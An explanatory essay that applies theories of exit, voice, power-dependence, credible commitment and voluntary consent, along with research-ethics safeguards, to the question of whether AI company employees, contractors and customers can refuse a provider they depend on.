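# Can AI company staff, contractors and customers refuse a company they depend on?

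## What refusal and dependence mean here

An AI company, or provider, employs staff to develop models and sells access to them. Refusal means declining to do, approve or use something that the other party wants, such as a task, a policy, a release or a product. The people and organizations that deal with a provider sometimes want to refuse, but they can rarely do so without consequences, because they usually need something it controls.

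Employees depend on a provider for pay, often for equity (shares, or rights to shares, that become theirs over several years of work) and sometimes for a visa that the employer sponsors. Contractors work for the provider without being its employees. They include data workers who write or label training examples, red-teamers who attack a model to find its faults, and outside evaluators who test it. Most need the next contract, and evaluators also need continued access to the models. Customers are the firms, agencies and other bodies that use a provider's model in their own work or products. They could lose a working system. A bank that has written its software around one model, for example, must spend money and time to replace it while still serving its own clients.

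### Four acts of refusal

"Refusing" can describe four different acts, and they carry different risks.

- **Declining a task.** An engineer will not approve a test result, a data worker turns down an assignment, a customer leaves a new feature switched off. The relationship goes on.
- **Objecting internally.** Someone tells a manager, the board or the provider's account team that a decision is wrong, and may still do the work.
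- **Disclosing outside.** Someone takes the matter to a regulator, a journalist or the public.
- **Leaving or switching.** An employee resigns, a contractor does not renew, a customer moves to another provider.

The economist Albert Hirschman supplied the usual vocabulary in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. His later *Exit, Voice, and the State* explains that discontented members or customers can voice their complaints while they stay, or exit and take their business elsewhere. Objecting is voice, resigning is exit, and disclosure is voice addressed to outsiders. Declining a task is harder to place, because the person stays but withdraws a piece of work. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) defines exit broadly enough to include a citizen who responds to a bad policy by working less. Under that definition, declining a task would count as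 a small exit.

Whether to leave and whether to speak are separate decisions, as Brian Barry pointed out in an early criticism of Hirschman that Schoppa recalls in *Taking Voice Seriously*. A researcher can do both by resigning and publishing her reasons, or neither by staying and keeping her doubts to herself.

### Dependence as the other side's power

The sociologist Richard Emerson gave a compact account of why refusal costs anything at all. Power, Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argued, belongs to a relation between two parties and not to either of them alone, so that calling someone powerful means little until one adds over whom. In his account, A depends on B more the more A cares about goals that B controls, and less the more easily A can reach those goals elsewhere, counting what the alternatives would cost. B's power over A is the amount of resistance on A's part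 that B could overcome. Emerson's premise sets the two equal:

*power of B over A = dependence of A on B*

The same equation holds with A and B swapped. An engineer who most wants to work on the largest models, and could do so at only a few companies, depends heavily on her employer even if a bank would hire her tomorrow at the same salary. If the employer has nobody else who can do her job, it depends on her too. Their power is then balanced, but each can still seriously harm the other.

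Emerson derived four ways in which a weaker party can reduce an imbalance of power. It can care less about what the stronger party controls, find another source for it, raise the stronger party's stake in the relation, or join with others so that the stronger party has no alternative to them. An employer can also be the weaker party, when other companies would gladly hire its staff, and it can then raise their stake in staying. Emerson observed that the most valued members of a group are usually the least dependent on it and the first to break away, and that groups hold them by giving them status and money. Equity that vests over years fits this description well, because it rewards the staff whom a provider would find hardest to replace and gives them more to lose.

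People can also ease the strain without changing who holds power, by revising their values until the demand no longer hurts. Emerson called this cost reduction. An engineer who has let one safety test slide may come to believe that the test never mattered. She then complies without discomfort, but she is just as exposed to the next demand.

### How the threat of leaving gives weight to speaking

Hirschman never formally modeled how exit and voice affect each other. Clark and colleagues did, using a game between a government and a citizen whose structure also applies to a provider and someone who depends on it. The government has taken a benefit worth 1 from the citizen. She can leave, for a payoff of *E*, stay silent, for a payoff of 0, or protest, which lowers her payoff by *c*. If she protests, the government either returns the benefit or ignores her. If it ignores her, she chooses again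 between leaving and staying. The government values her staying at *L*.

The solution starts from the last move and works backwards. A citizen whom the government has ignored will leave only if *E* is greater than 0. If she would stay, the government ignores her, because it then keeps both the benefit and the citizen, worth 1 + *L*. If she would leave, the government compares keeping the benefit without her, worth 1, with returning the benefit and keeping her, worth *L*. It gives way only if *L* is greater than 1. Protest therefore works when the citizen would leave and the government needs her more than it needs what it took. Even then, she will protest only if *E* is no greater than 1 − *c*. If her alternative is better than that, she leaves without protesting.

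People may keep quiet whether or not they have power. Citizens who cannot leave keep quiet because protest would be useless. In the version of Clark and colleagues' model where the government first decides whether to take a benefit from citizens, those who can credibly leave and whom the government needs also keep quiet, because it never takes anything from them. If nobody refuses anything at a provider, the staff might have nowhere else to go, or the provider might be afraid to provoke them. The provider's own dependence can also stay hidden. The East German government looked independent of its citizens until Hungary opened its border with Austria in 1989. Once people could leave, they also protested, and the government turned out to need them.

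*A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* (2006), by Scott Gehlbach, offers one reason a provider would bargain with people rather than let them leave. In the model, a departure wastes something of value to both sides, and voice lets members claim a share of what the organization saves by preventing it.

Schoppa objects that both models leave out how people come to act together. They treat that problem as already solved, or as settled before the bargaining starts, but people often organize because they cannot leave. On this view, people have influence when leaving is easy and again when they have no way out. They have less in between, where enough of the discontented can leave that those who remain never build up pressure. The argument was made for states and fits companies only in part, because an employee can nearly always quit if they accept some loss. Still, the middle case seems to apply to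 AI providers, because a provider whose most employable critics resign one at a time loses the people best placed to lead a collective objection.

### What makes a refusal credible

A refusal is credible when the other party has reason to believe that the refuser will carry it out despite the harm to themselves. The idea comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, whose essay on it became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) credits the book with a fundamental influence on game theory.

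In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) distinguished two kinds of statement that sound like threats. In the first, a person reports her existing incentives. An engineer who would rather resign than ship a model, and tells her manager so, is giving him information. In the second, a person threatens to do something she would not want to do when the time came. That threat fails unless she can rearrange or display her incentives so that carrying it out would then be in her interest.

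Schelling's example is a man who wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. If he only says he will go no higher, the seller has no proof. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000, more than the house is worth to him, so $16,000 becomes his true limit. The seller must accept that price or lose the sale, unless the seller can persuade the third party to release him from the bet, a weakness that Schelling noted.

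Few people bet money on their refusals, but they can stake their reputation on them. An engineer who signs a public pledge would embarrass herself by backing down, and a customer that has promised its own clients never to use a certain feature would have to break that promise. Schelling also thought commitments to a principle held better than commitments to a quantity. "This test runs before every release" is easier to hold to than "we need nine more days". All these commitments work by giving up freedom of choice, so if the provider has committed itself in the same way, both sides are stuck.

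### Two conditions and a worked example

From these accounts one can write down a condition for each side. The refuser will carry out the refusal if

*cost of complying > chance of punishment × loss from punishment*

and the provider will yield if

*cost of losing or fighting the refuser > cost of giving way.*

The cost of complying is the amount the person would pay to avoid it, whether for reasons of conscience, professional standing or legal risk. For a refusal to be credible, the provider must also be able to see that the refuser's condition holds. When someone refuses by resigning or switching providers, much of the loss follows from the act itself, so the chance of loss is close to 1. Multiplying the loss by its chance is also a simplification, because someone with no savings may fear a small chance of ruin far more than the average loss suggests.

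Suppose an engineer's employer plans to release a model without one of its usual safety tests, and her manager asks her to let it pass. The numbers in this example are invented. Complying would cost her the equivalent of $60,000. She estimates that if she objects and refuses to work on the release until the test has run, she has a 40% chance of being dismissed, which would cost her $300,000, much of it in equity. Her expected loss from refusing is 0.4 × $300,000 = $120,000, twice the cost of complying, so she complies. Her employer would lose $500,000 by delaying the release but only $200,000 by replacing her, so it would have replaced her if she had refused.

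| What changes | Term affected | Does she refuse? | Does the provider yield? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She can object anonymously | Chance of punishment falls to 10%; expected loss $30,000 | Yes, by objecting | No |
| She has another job offer | Loss falls to $100,000; expected loss $40,000 | Yes | No |
| Nobody else can do her job | Provider's cost of losing her rises to $700,000 | No, if she still expects a 40% chance of dismissal | It would, if she refused |
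| Two equally valuable colleagues would join her | Provider's cost of losing all three is $600,000 | No, if she still expects a 40% chance of dismissal | It would, if they refused |
| Job offer and two colleagues who also refuse | Both of the above | Yes | Yes |

In practice the terms are correlated. A provider that dismisses an engineer it cannot replace harms itself, so being hard to replace should also lower her chance of being punished, provided she knows how hard she is to replace. Refusing as a group can protect individuals in the same way, although the first person to speak lacks this protection. Whether colleagues join may depend on what the manager asked for. Emerson gives the example of a dean who can make a professor hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty support the demand. If the dean ordered the professor to polish the dean's car, they would side with the professor.

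Anonymous objectors have less leverage, because a provider cannot fear losing someone it cannot identify and because, as Schelling stressed, staking a reputation requires publicity. Their objections have to persuade by their content or reach someone with the authority to act on them.

Neither condition measures whether a refusal is voluntary, meaning the refuser's own choice and not the product of someone else's control (accounts differ on what this requires). Suppose the engineer has freely decided to resign if the test does not run, and has savings that nobody at work knows about. Her manager knows she has a mortgage and a visa that depends on the job, and expects her to back down. Her refusal is voluntary but not credible, and she may have to resign before anyone believes her. When a freelance red-teamer with plenty of other clients turns down an assignment, the provider believes him at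 once but offers the work to the next person on its list.

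## When a choice made under dependence is voluntary

An engineer who approves skipping a safety test because she cannot afford to lose her job has made a decision, but philosophers and research ethicists disagree about whether it was voluntary. The answer matters because people usually have to bear the consequences of their voluntary choices. It also matters because her employer would like to treat her approval as genuine agreement, and forced approval may not be valid.

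Coercion and undue influence are the usual ways a choice fails to be voluntary. Coercion means getting someone to act by threatening to make them worse off than they are entitled to be. Undue influence distorts a choice without a threat, through improper pressure or an excessive inducement. Some philosophers, however, would define coercion without reference to entitlement, and others think a choice can be involuntary even when nobody has tried to influence it.

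### Four cases

Four hypothetical cases bring out the disagreements.

- *The bonus.* A provider offers an engineer $400,000, which it does not owe her, if she agrees not to discuss a fault she has found in a model. If she declines, her job and pay continue as before. She accepts.
- *The equity.* A provider tells a departing engineer that it will cancel shares she has already earned unless she promises never to criticize the company, a demand much like the one in OpenAI's former exit agreements. She signs.
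- *The visa.* A manager asks an engineer to approve a safety test that the engineer considers inadequate. His right to live in the country ends with his job. Nobody mentions this, but he thinks of it and approves the test.
- *The hospital.* A hospital has built its records system around one provider's model, and no other supplier could take over within a year. When the contract ends, the provider will renew it only if it may train on doctors' notes. The hospital agrees.

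### Others' rights

The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that having few options does not make a choice involuntary if the people who limited those options acted within their rights. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined 26 women and 26 men who all want to marry and who all rank the other sex in the same order. The most desired pair marry, then the next, until the last two can marry only each other or nobody. Both would have preferred someone else, but Nozick counted their marriage as voluntary because the others had only exercised their right to choose. He reasoned the same way about a worker who must work or starve.

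The argument is persuasive in the marriage case. Everyone's options depend on what other people choose, and if that were enough to make a choice involuntary, hardly any choice would be voluntary.

But someone can act within his rights and still leave another person no real choice. Suppose a bouncer who has every right to remove a patron tells her to leave or be carried out, and she walks out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* entry observes that her walking out may be no more voluntary than being carried. In *Freedom, Force and Choice*, Olsaretti (1998) argued that Nozick's account contains fatal mistakes and that libertarian defenses of the unregulated market rely on that account. Wysocki (2020), in *Problems With the Notion of Freedom and Voluntariness in Right Libertarianism*, also concluded that a purely rights-based idea of voluntariness is not enough on its own.

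On Nozick's view, the engineer's choice in the equity case is involuntary, as most people would expect, because the provider has no right to cancel shares that belong to the engineer. In the visa case, the engineer approves the test voluntarily if the employer has the right to dismiss him and the state has the right to enforce its immigration law. A libertarian who believes in open borders would deny that the state has this right, and so would have to call the same choice involuntary.

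### A moral baseline

Nozick had earlier written the essay that shaped the modern debate about coercion. In the simplified form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, his 1969 analysis holds that P coerces Q if and only if

- P aims to keep Q from doing A;
- P tells Q that if Q does A, P will bring about something that makes A less desirable to Q than not doing A;
- Q finds this credible;
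- Q does not do A, partly to make that consequence less likely.

The equity case meets these conditions. The bonus does not, although it can be described as a threat, as any offer can, by saying that the engineer will go without $400,000 if she talks about the fault. A proposal is a threat if the outcome Q likes less is worse than a baseline, the situation Q would normally be in. An engineer who turns down the bonus still has what she had before, so the bonus is an offer. If the departing engineer owns shares worth $1 million and refuses to sign, she loses $1 million that she already had, so she has been threatened.

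"Normally" is ambiguous, though. Nozick showed this with the case of a slave owner who regularly beats his slave and one day proposes to spare him if he does a certain task. The proposal is an offer compared with what the slave expects, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat him. Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987), which became the standard work on the subject, uses the moral baseline. It holds that a proposal is coercive when the proposer would leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be, which usually means violating her rights, and she has no reasonable choice but to give in.

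A medical example gives this account much of its appeal. *Distinguishing appropriate from inappropriate conditions on research participation* (Steel and Wendler, 2022) describes a patient who will die of cancer unless she has surgery. She has no acceptable alternative and may feel little control over the decision, but her consent is valid and the surgeon does nothing wrong by operating. On Wertheimer's account, this is because the surgeon has not threatened to take away anything she has a right to.

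Whether someone has a reasonable choice depends partly on what she is being threatened into doing. If she is threatened with a beating, she might have no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, but refusing to commit murder could still be a reasonable choice. Similarly, the threat to an engineer's shares might excuse her for promising silence but not for certifying a dangerous model as safe.

Coercion is hard to identify because one must first settle who is entitled to what. A mafia that threatens to destroy a shop unless the owner pays is coercing the owner, but a just state that threatens to seize the shop over unpaid taxes arguably is not, although the method is much the same. In the equity case, the grant documents may let the provider cancel earned shares, and its lawyers will then argue that the engineer never had an unconditional right to them. She can answer that doing the work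 gave her a moral right to the shares. Wertheimer's test covers moral rights as well as legal ones, but applying it here requires deciding who owns them.

### An acceptable alternative

Serena Olsaretti holds that an action is non-voluntary if the person does it because there is no acceptable alternative, and voluntary otherwise (as described in Colburn 2008, *The Concept of Voluntariness*). An objective standard, such as well-being, determines what is acceptable, so someone who thinks champagne is the only acceptable drink still drinks it voluntarily.

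Olsaretti gives the example of Daisy, who lives in a desert city and stays because the journey out would kill her. Nobody prevents her from leaving, so she is free to go, but she does not stay voluntarily. Wendy lives happily in a city surrounded by an impenetrable fence. She is not free to leave, but she stays voluntarily, because the fence is not her reason for staying. Likewise, an engineer who would have approved the test even with a secure right of residence approves it voluntarily.

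The argument for this account is about responsibility. It seems unfair to make people bear the consequences of a choice they made only because every alternative was unacceptable. Olsaretti thinks this undermines one libertarian defense of hazardous work, which is that the workers agreed to it.

On this account, whether a choice is voluntary depends on the person's reasons for making it, and therefore also on her beliefs. Colburn imagines a robber who points an empty gun at a bank manager, who thinks it is loaded and opens the safe. She had an acceptable alternative, but she acted because she believed she had none, so her action was non-voluntary. The departing engineer is in a similar position if she did not know that the provider could never lawfully have carried out its threat. Telling employees what their employer cannot do to them may therefore make their choices more voluntary without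 giving them any new options.

Colburn also found a problem that bears on refusal. Someone may jump into a pond to save a drowning baby because no other course is morally acceptable. If every kind of unacceptability counts, the rescuer acts non-voluntarily. So does an engineer who refuses to release a dangerous model because she finds every alternative morally unacceptable, and the most principled refusals would then be the least voluntary. Colburn therefore counted only prudential harm, meaning serious damage to the chooser's own well-being, or to that of people whose well-being she treats as her own. The damage must also be more than she could reasonably be expected to bear. Olsaretti disagreed in *The Concept of Voluntariness – A Reply*, arguing that the moral character of the options can affect voluntariness.

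This disagreement affects whether the hospital director's choice counts as voluntary. She might accept the new terms because losing the system would endanger patients and she believes she has a duty to protect them. Under Colburn's restriction, she then acts voluntarily because she acts for a moral reason. The exception is if she has come to see her patients' well-being as her own and that is her only reason for accepting. Olsaretti's version leaves more room to say that her choice was not voluntary.

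Steel and Wendler's cancer patient is a difficult case for any account of this kind, because she too agrees for lack of an acceptable alternative. But her case may only show that valid consent differs from responsibility. Her consent permits the surgeon to operate, but it would still be unfair to tell her that she must bear all the consequences because she chose the operation.

### Four conditions and controlling influence

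Researchers who recruit patients, prisoners or their own employees need a practical test of whether consent is voluntary. Appelbaum, Lidz and Klitzman (2009), in *Voluntariness of Consent to Research*, derived one from the law of informed consent. They treat a decision as involuntary only if some influence on it meets four conditions.

- It is *external*. Fear or confusion may make a decision unwise but not involuntary. The US Supreme Court upheld the confession of a man who said that hallucinated voices had told him to confess, because he had no evidence that the police had coerced him.
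- It is *intentional*. Another person must have meant to influence the choice.
- It is *illegitimate*. By generally accepted moral norms, that person had no right to exert influence in this way.
- It is *causally linked* to the choice. If the person would have agreed anyway, the pressure may be reprehensible, but the decision is still voluntary.

A spouse may threaten to leave unless their partner enters a treatment study. A doctor may not threaten to stop treating a patient who declines to join one, because the doctor has taken on a duty to that patient. An employer could resemble either. Like the spouse, an employer is often free to end the relationship. But a company that has brought someone to another country, or asked staff to report safety problems, may have taken on duties that make some threats illegitimate. It is harder to judge which threats are legitimate for AI companies than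 for doctors, because the norms for AI companies are less settled.

The visa case doesn't meet the intentional condition, because nobody used the visa to influence the engineer. If the manager had said, "Think about your visa," the engineer's choice might not count as voluntary, because the manager would be exploiting his situation on purpose. Appelbaum and colleagues warn that such influence is easier to attempt and harder to detect in hierarchical organizations. If an engineer imagines a threat that his manager never intended, his choice may be voluntary in law, but Appelbaum and colleagues still consider it ethically troubling. A manager who learns of the mistake can correct it.

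In *The concept of voluntary consent*, Nelson, Beauchamp and colleagues (2011) sought to define voluntary action without relying on moral judgments. They require only that the action be intentional and that the person be substantially free from controlling influences. The choice need not also be authentic, in the sense of expressing who the person really is. They proposed a Decision Making Control Instrument to measure how far people feel that they, and not others, control their decisions.

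This has the advantage of separating whether someone controlled a choice from whether controlling it was wrong. Wertheimer (2012) objected in *Voluntary Consent* that no value-neutral concept can explain when and why consent is invalid, and the cancer patient's case again supports him. A measure of perceived control has another weakness when people depend on each other for years, because an engineer who has persuaded herself that a skipped test never mattered, as in Emerson's cost reduction, might report that she was fully in control.

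### Whether circumstances alone can undermine a choice

Appelbaum and colleagues hold that poverty, a lack of other treatments or the culture of a workplace can profoundly influence a decision but do not make it involuntary, except perhaps in extraordinary cases. Otherwise, they argue, nobody who is poor or works at an academic medical center could decide whether to take part in research. Nelson and colleagues hold that constraining situations may or may not undermine voluntariness, depending on the circumstances and on the person's psychological capacities. *What We Learned About Voluntariness and Consent* (2011), a reply in the same journal, took up the case for including "background situations" and understanding in the analysis.

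Fisher introduced the term "structural coercion" in 2013 to describe how social, economic and political conditions compel people to enroll in studies, even when no researcher threatens them, according to *Structural coercion in the context of community engagement in global health research*. In a passage quoted in *The 'empty choice'*, Fisher points out that people may turn to research to reduce a danger they already face. The poor in the United States, for example, may join a trial because it is among the easiest kinds of health care or paid work to get.

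However, Bull and Lindegger (2011), in *Ensuring Consent to Research is Voluntary*, count the presumption that participants are the best judges of their own interests as part of respect for persons. Taking an option away from people who have few would also be a poor way to help them. These are reasons to let people choose, but they do not establish that the choice is voluntary. One can let the visa holder's decision stand and still doubt that his approval is good evidence that the test was adequate.

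His position fits the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of domination well. One party dominates another if it can step in and impose its will at any time, even if it rarely does, so the weaker party must always consider how to keep its favor when making choices. A manager who has never mentioned the visa may still have this power.

### Where the verdicts split

| Case | Others' rights | Moral baseline | Acceptable alternative | Four conditions | Controlling influence |
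|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus | Voluntary | Not coerced | Voluntary | Voluntary, unless the money makes her ignore or undervalue the risks | Voluntary, unless the offer controls her |
| Equity | Not voluntary | Coerced, if she had no reasonable way to refuse | Depends on how she would live without the shares | Not voluntary, if the threat is why she signed | Not voluntary, if the threat controls her |
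| Visa | Voluntary, if employer and state acted within their rights | Not coerced | Not voluntary, if leaving the country would harm him seriously | Voluntary | Depends on his circumstances and capacities |
| Hospital | Voluntary | Not coerced, unless it is owed renewal on the old terms | Not voluntary, if losing the system is unacceptable | Voluntary, if the demand is legitimate | Depends on the circumstances |

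The accounts disagree about the equity case because Nozick, Wertheimer, and Appelbaum and colleagues look mainly at what the other party did, while Olsaretti looks at the chooser's remaining options. Suppose the engineer has a good job waiting and ample savings. Losing $1 million would hurt, but her life would still be acceptable, so by Olsaretti's test she signs voluntarily even though the provider has threatened to take her property. In the visa case, the provider has threatened nothing, but the engineer may have no acceptable alternative.

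Each approach suits a different purpose. A provider's own conduct should matter most when it wants to rely on someone's signature, because nobody should profit from a wrongful threat, even if the victim is rich. An employee's alternatives matter more when we are deciding whether to blame her for complying or to take her silence as agreement.

Whether the hospital's choice is voluntary depends largely on how it came to have only one supplier. David Zimmerman imagined an employer who offers a destitute person on an island a bare living. If the employer has also prevented her from building a boat, Zimmerman would call the offer coercive, because it should be compared with what she could have had without the employer's interference. A provider that deliberately made the hospital's records impossible to move would resemble this employer. If the provider had simply built the best product, Zimmerman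 might accuse it of exploitation but not of coercion.

Joan McGregor thought the origin of the advantage did not matter. On her account, bargaining power becomes coercive when the weaker party depends on the stronger, and the stronger party can influence whether some serious evil happens to the weaker and takes advantage of this. Her account would cover the hospital even if the provider had done nothing to shut out its rivals. But it comes close to treating any hard bargain with a dependent party as coercion when health or safety is at stake.

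### Why an offer too good to refuse is not a threat

When people say they could not refuse a very large offer, they usually mean that refusing would have been foolish. In Colburn's version of Olsaretti's account, an option must be judged unacceptable on its own merits, so keeping one's present job does not become unacceptable when somebody offers $400,000. *Payment in challenge studies*, an article on paying volunteers whom researchers deliberately infect with a disease, applies Wertheimer's test with the same result, because payment makes one option better and leaves the volunteer free to decline.

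Joel Feinberg's account gives a different answer because he measured coercion by the pressure on a person's will, and a tempting enough offer can exert as much pressure as a threat. But if pressure alone excused people, it would also excuse those who harm others for wealth or fame. Few people would excuse an engineer who concealed a dangerous fault for money.

An offer can still amount to undue influence. Appelbaum and colleagues report that most commentators think this happens when the offer leads someone to ignore or undervalue the risks. But they find no agreement on the point at which an offer has that effect, and it probably varies with the person's finances and alternatives. *Compensation for cures* questions whether experts can judge this better than people who understand the risks for themselves.

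The experiments that Appelbaum and colleagues review give only limited support to the worry that payment distorts judgment. In two of them, one with pharmacy students and one with patients from a hypertension clinic, participants considered hypothetical studies with different risks and payments. Higher payments made people more willing to enroll but did not change how risky they thought the studies were. But the students offered more money were less willing to tell investigators about activities that might have excluded them from a study. Members of a jury pool who considered a $500 payment mostly thought it would influence other people but not themselves.

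The result about disclosure is more relevant to the bonus, because the provider is buying concealment. Unlike a research volunteer, who takes both the money and the risk, the engineer takes the money while users of the model bear the risk. She can therefore judge the risk perfectly well and accept anyway. Her silence is then voluntary, which makes her more responsible for it. The objection to such a bonus has to be that it harms people who had no part in the bargain.

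### When withdrawing an expected benefit is a threat

Suppose instead that a provider has paid its engineers a discretionary bonus every year, and this year tells one of them that she will get hers only if she keeps quiet about the fault. If she speaks up, she will be worse off than she expected, but no worse off than she is entitled to be if the provider never promised the bonus.

Nozick's 1969 essay and Wertheimer's book give different answers here. When the expected and moral baselines diverge, Nozick used the one the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer the moral baseline, under which nobody beats him, and the engineer would prefer the expected one, under which she gets her bonus. On Nozick's account, the proposal to her is therefore a threat. For Wertheimer, it is a threat only if she has a right to the money. The course handout *Coercion* (2026), which explains Harry Frankfurt's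 criticism of Nozick, includes an example that favors Wertheimer's answer. A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, but he has only made them a poorer offer.

Steel and Wendler offer a more practical test, which is whether the person has a right to the benefit without the new condition. In their example, a charity provides government-funded meals to people who meet its criteria, and a worker there tells one of them that he must bring a bottle of wine or go hungry. The worker is coercing him, because he already has a right to the meal. If the same worker invites an acquaintance to dinner at home on condition that he brings wine, that is not coercion, because the acquaintance has no right to the dinner.

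Earned shares resemble the charity's meal, and a truly discretionary bonus resembles the private dinner. The hospital's position depends on when the provider makes its demand. If the provider threatens to cut off the service halfway through a contract unless it may train on doctors' notes, it is threatening to withhold something the hospital is owed. If it makes the same demand at renewal, it is normally offering worse terms. But if the provider spent years assuring the hospital that it could count on renewal, the hospital may have a moral claim that isn't in the contract.

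Even where no such claim exists, a provider can do wrong by attaching the condition. Blackmailers often threaten to do something permissible in itself, such as revealing a true fact. A company may be free to let a contractor's agreement expire but still wrong to use that freedom to stop the contractor from reporting a danger.

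## What research ethics does for people who cannot easily say no

Doctors were recruiting their own patients for medical research, professors their own students and armies their own soldiers. Regulators had to decide whether to allow this and on what terms, although philosophers had not agreed on when a choice is voluntary. Most of the resulting rules change who makes the request, and how, so that fewer people agree out of fear. They seldom require anyone to establish whether a particular person agreed freely.

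### From Nuremberg to the Common Rule

In 1947, American judges at Nuremberg convicted German doctors of experimenting on concentration camp prisoners. Their judgment set out ten principles for research on human beings, now known as the Nuremberg Code. The first makes voluntary consent essential and requires that the subject be "so situated as to be able to exercise free power of choice". A researcher who threatens nobody could still violate this principle, because it covers the subject's situation as well as the researcher's behavior.

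*The Belmont Report*, which a US national commission published in 1979, focuses more on behavior. It treats only overt, intentional threats as coercion, but an ordinary inducement can become undue influence if the subject is especially vulnerable. The commission thought that unjustifiable pressure usually comes from people in authority, especially when they can impose sanctions. It found prisoners a hard case because respecting them seemed to mean letting them volunteer, but prison conditions might subtly push them into studies they would otherwise avoid.

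The Common Rule, the regulation that most US federal agencies apply to the human research they conduct or fund, turns these principles into duties. An institutional review board, a committee that weighs the risks to subjects, must approve most studies before they begin. According to guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the board must check that investigators seek consent only in circumstances that give people enough opportunity to consider the decision and that "minimize the possibility of coercion or undue influence". It must also check that investigators tell people they will not lose any benefits to which they are otherwise entitled if they refuse or withdraw. A patient who declines therefore keeps her ordinary care but has no claim to the study's free treatment, which roughly matches Wertheimer's moral baseline.

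The rule requires additional safeguards when subjects are likely to be vulnerable to pressure, and gives children, prisoners and economically disadvantaged people as examples. It does not list students or employees, but HHS discusses both. A professor who offers extra credit for joining a study must offer another way to earn it that takes comparable time and effort. HHS considers the issues for employees essentially identical. An employee might fear losing a raise by declining, or hope for a promotion by agreeing, and HHS treats this as a concern even if the employee only imagines the connection. The engineer who approved a weak test while silently worrying about his visa made a voluntary choice by the four conditions of Appelbaum and colleagues, but HHS would still see a reason for safeguards.

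None of this bans employees from joining their employer's studies. David Resnik argues in *Employees as Research Participants* that a ban could harm their welfare and freedom. He would let them take part as long as joining, declining or withdrawing has no effect on hiring, promotion or performance evaluation.

### Prisoners and soldiers

Prisoners receive much stronger protection. Subpart C of the HHS regulations limits the kinds of research that may include them and sets conditions that go well beyond the consent form.

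- The advantages of taking part, compared with ordinary prison food, medical care and earnings, must not be so large that they impair a prisoner's ability to weigh the risks.
- The risks must be ones that volunteers outside prison would accept.
- Parole boards must not take participation into account, and prisoners must know this in advance.
- Most members of the review board must have no other connection with the prison, and at least one must be a prisoner or a prisoners' representative.

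The condition about outside volunteers cleverly uses the choices of people who can easily refuse as a check on what researchers may ask of people who cannot.

Soldiers have more freedom than prisoners, but military law can punish them for disobeying an order. The Department of the Air Force's *Protection of Human Subjects and Adherence to Ethical Standards* (2024) reproduces word for word the Defense Department's instruction on the subject, which prohibits supervisors, officers and others in the chain of command from influencing subordinates to take part in research. They also may not be present when researchers recruit their subordinates or obtain their consent, although they may attend separate sessions. According to Michigan State University's *MSU HRPP Manual Section 2-2-A*, which follows the version of the instruction in force since July 2025, the rules also cover the Defense Department's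 civilian employees and contractors. In a script by CNA, a research organization that runs focus groups with service members, the researchers wait until any leaders have left the room before telling the group that they can opt out.

When researchers recruit in a group for a study that poses more than minimal risk, the review board must also appoint an ombudsperson, an impartial advocate for the subjects. The ombudsperson cannot belong to the research team or have a conflict of interest. They attend the session to check that the presenters explain that participation is voluntary and follow the approved script. They should be available to anyone with concerns.

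Other provisions deal with risks that researchers cannot remove. If people could lose a security clearance or other privileged access by taking part, the consent form must say so. Commanders must approve any study of their personnel, but they may not influence anyone's answer when researchers ask them to take part.

For detainees and prisoners of war, the instruction prohibits research altogether, apart from experimental treatment for a patient's own condition, given with informed consent. The department evidently does not trust any consent procedure to work where one side has so much power. However, the instruction no longer requires an independent research monitor for studies with more than minimal risk, as it did until 2020, according to a policy of the cancer research center Fred Hutch.

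### How free participants say they felt

Researchers have rarely measured whether people feel able to refuse. In a preliminary study, Appelbaum and colleagues interviewed 88 people who had recently agreed to join clinical trials on cancer, HIV, heart disease, depression or substance abuse at one university medical center. The researchers asked about offers, pressures and threats, and how much each had mattered.

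Thirty-one of the 88 people reported an offer, usually of money, but 26 of them rated its importance in the lower half of a ten-point scale. Three people reported pressure and nobody reported a threat. When rating how voluntary their decision had been, 73 of 85 chose the highest score, and only one gave a score as low as five out of ten. People who cared more about helping others scored slightly higher on a scale of perceived coercion, possibly because they felt morally compelled to take part. Colburn saw a similar difficulty with the rescuer at the pond.

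The results are reassuring about those trials but are little evidence about subordinates. Everyone in the sample had agreed to join a trial, and that trial's staff had asked if they were willing to hear about the interviews, so the sample was unlikely to include people who had refused or who resented having agreed. The method also depends on people noticing and admitting that someone influenced them. And an engineer who turns down a task still has to work for the same manager, whereas a patient can normally turn down a trial without losing their doctor.

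Results from poorer countries are less reassuring. Appelbaum and colleagues cite studies in Africa and Asia in which many participants did not feel free to decide whether to join or withdraw, though they seldom blamed the researchers. Some participants may not have known their rights. For *Tailoring Consent to Context*, researchers asked fieldworkers and others about patients who depended on a charity for treatment of podoconiosis, a disease that makes the legs swell. It was unclear whether these patients knew they could refuse to take part in research and still get their routine care. Some of the researchers proposed asking patients questions to check this before enrolling them.

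Review boards do not apply the rules consistently. Klitzman's *How IRBs view and make decisions about coercion and undue influence* reports interviews with 39 leaders or administrators and 7 members of US boards. The boards often used "coercion" and "undue inducement" as synonyms, and they defined "undue inducement" in different ways. None of this research shows how many more people refuse when their superior leaves the room, so the case for that safeguard rests on an argument about incentives.

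### From research subjects to lab staff

The same argument can be made about people who work for AI companies.

1. When someone who can punish a refusal asks a subordinate to take part in research, the subordinate's agreement is weak evidence of what they want.
2. It is weak because of the possible punishment, and not because of anything peculiar to research.
3. A provider can punish staff and contractors for refusing, by dismissing them, passing them over for promotion or not renewing their contracts.
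4. Their compliance is therefore also weak evidence that they agree.

This conclusion concerns only what a provider, or anyone else, can infer when nobody objects. It does not invalidate the consent of people who depend on the provider or excuse them for what they do.

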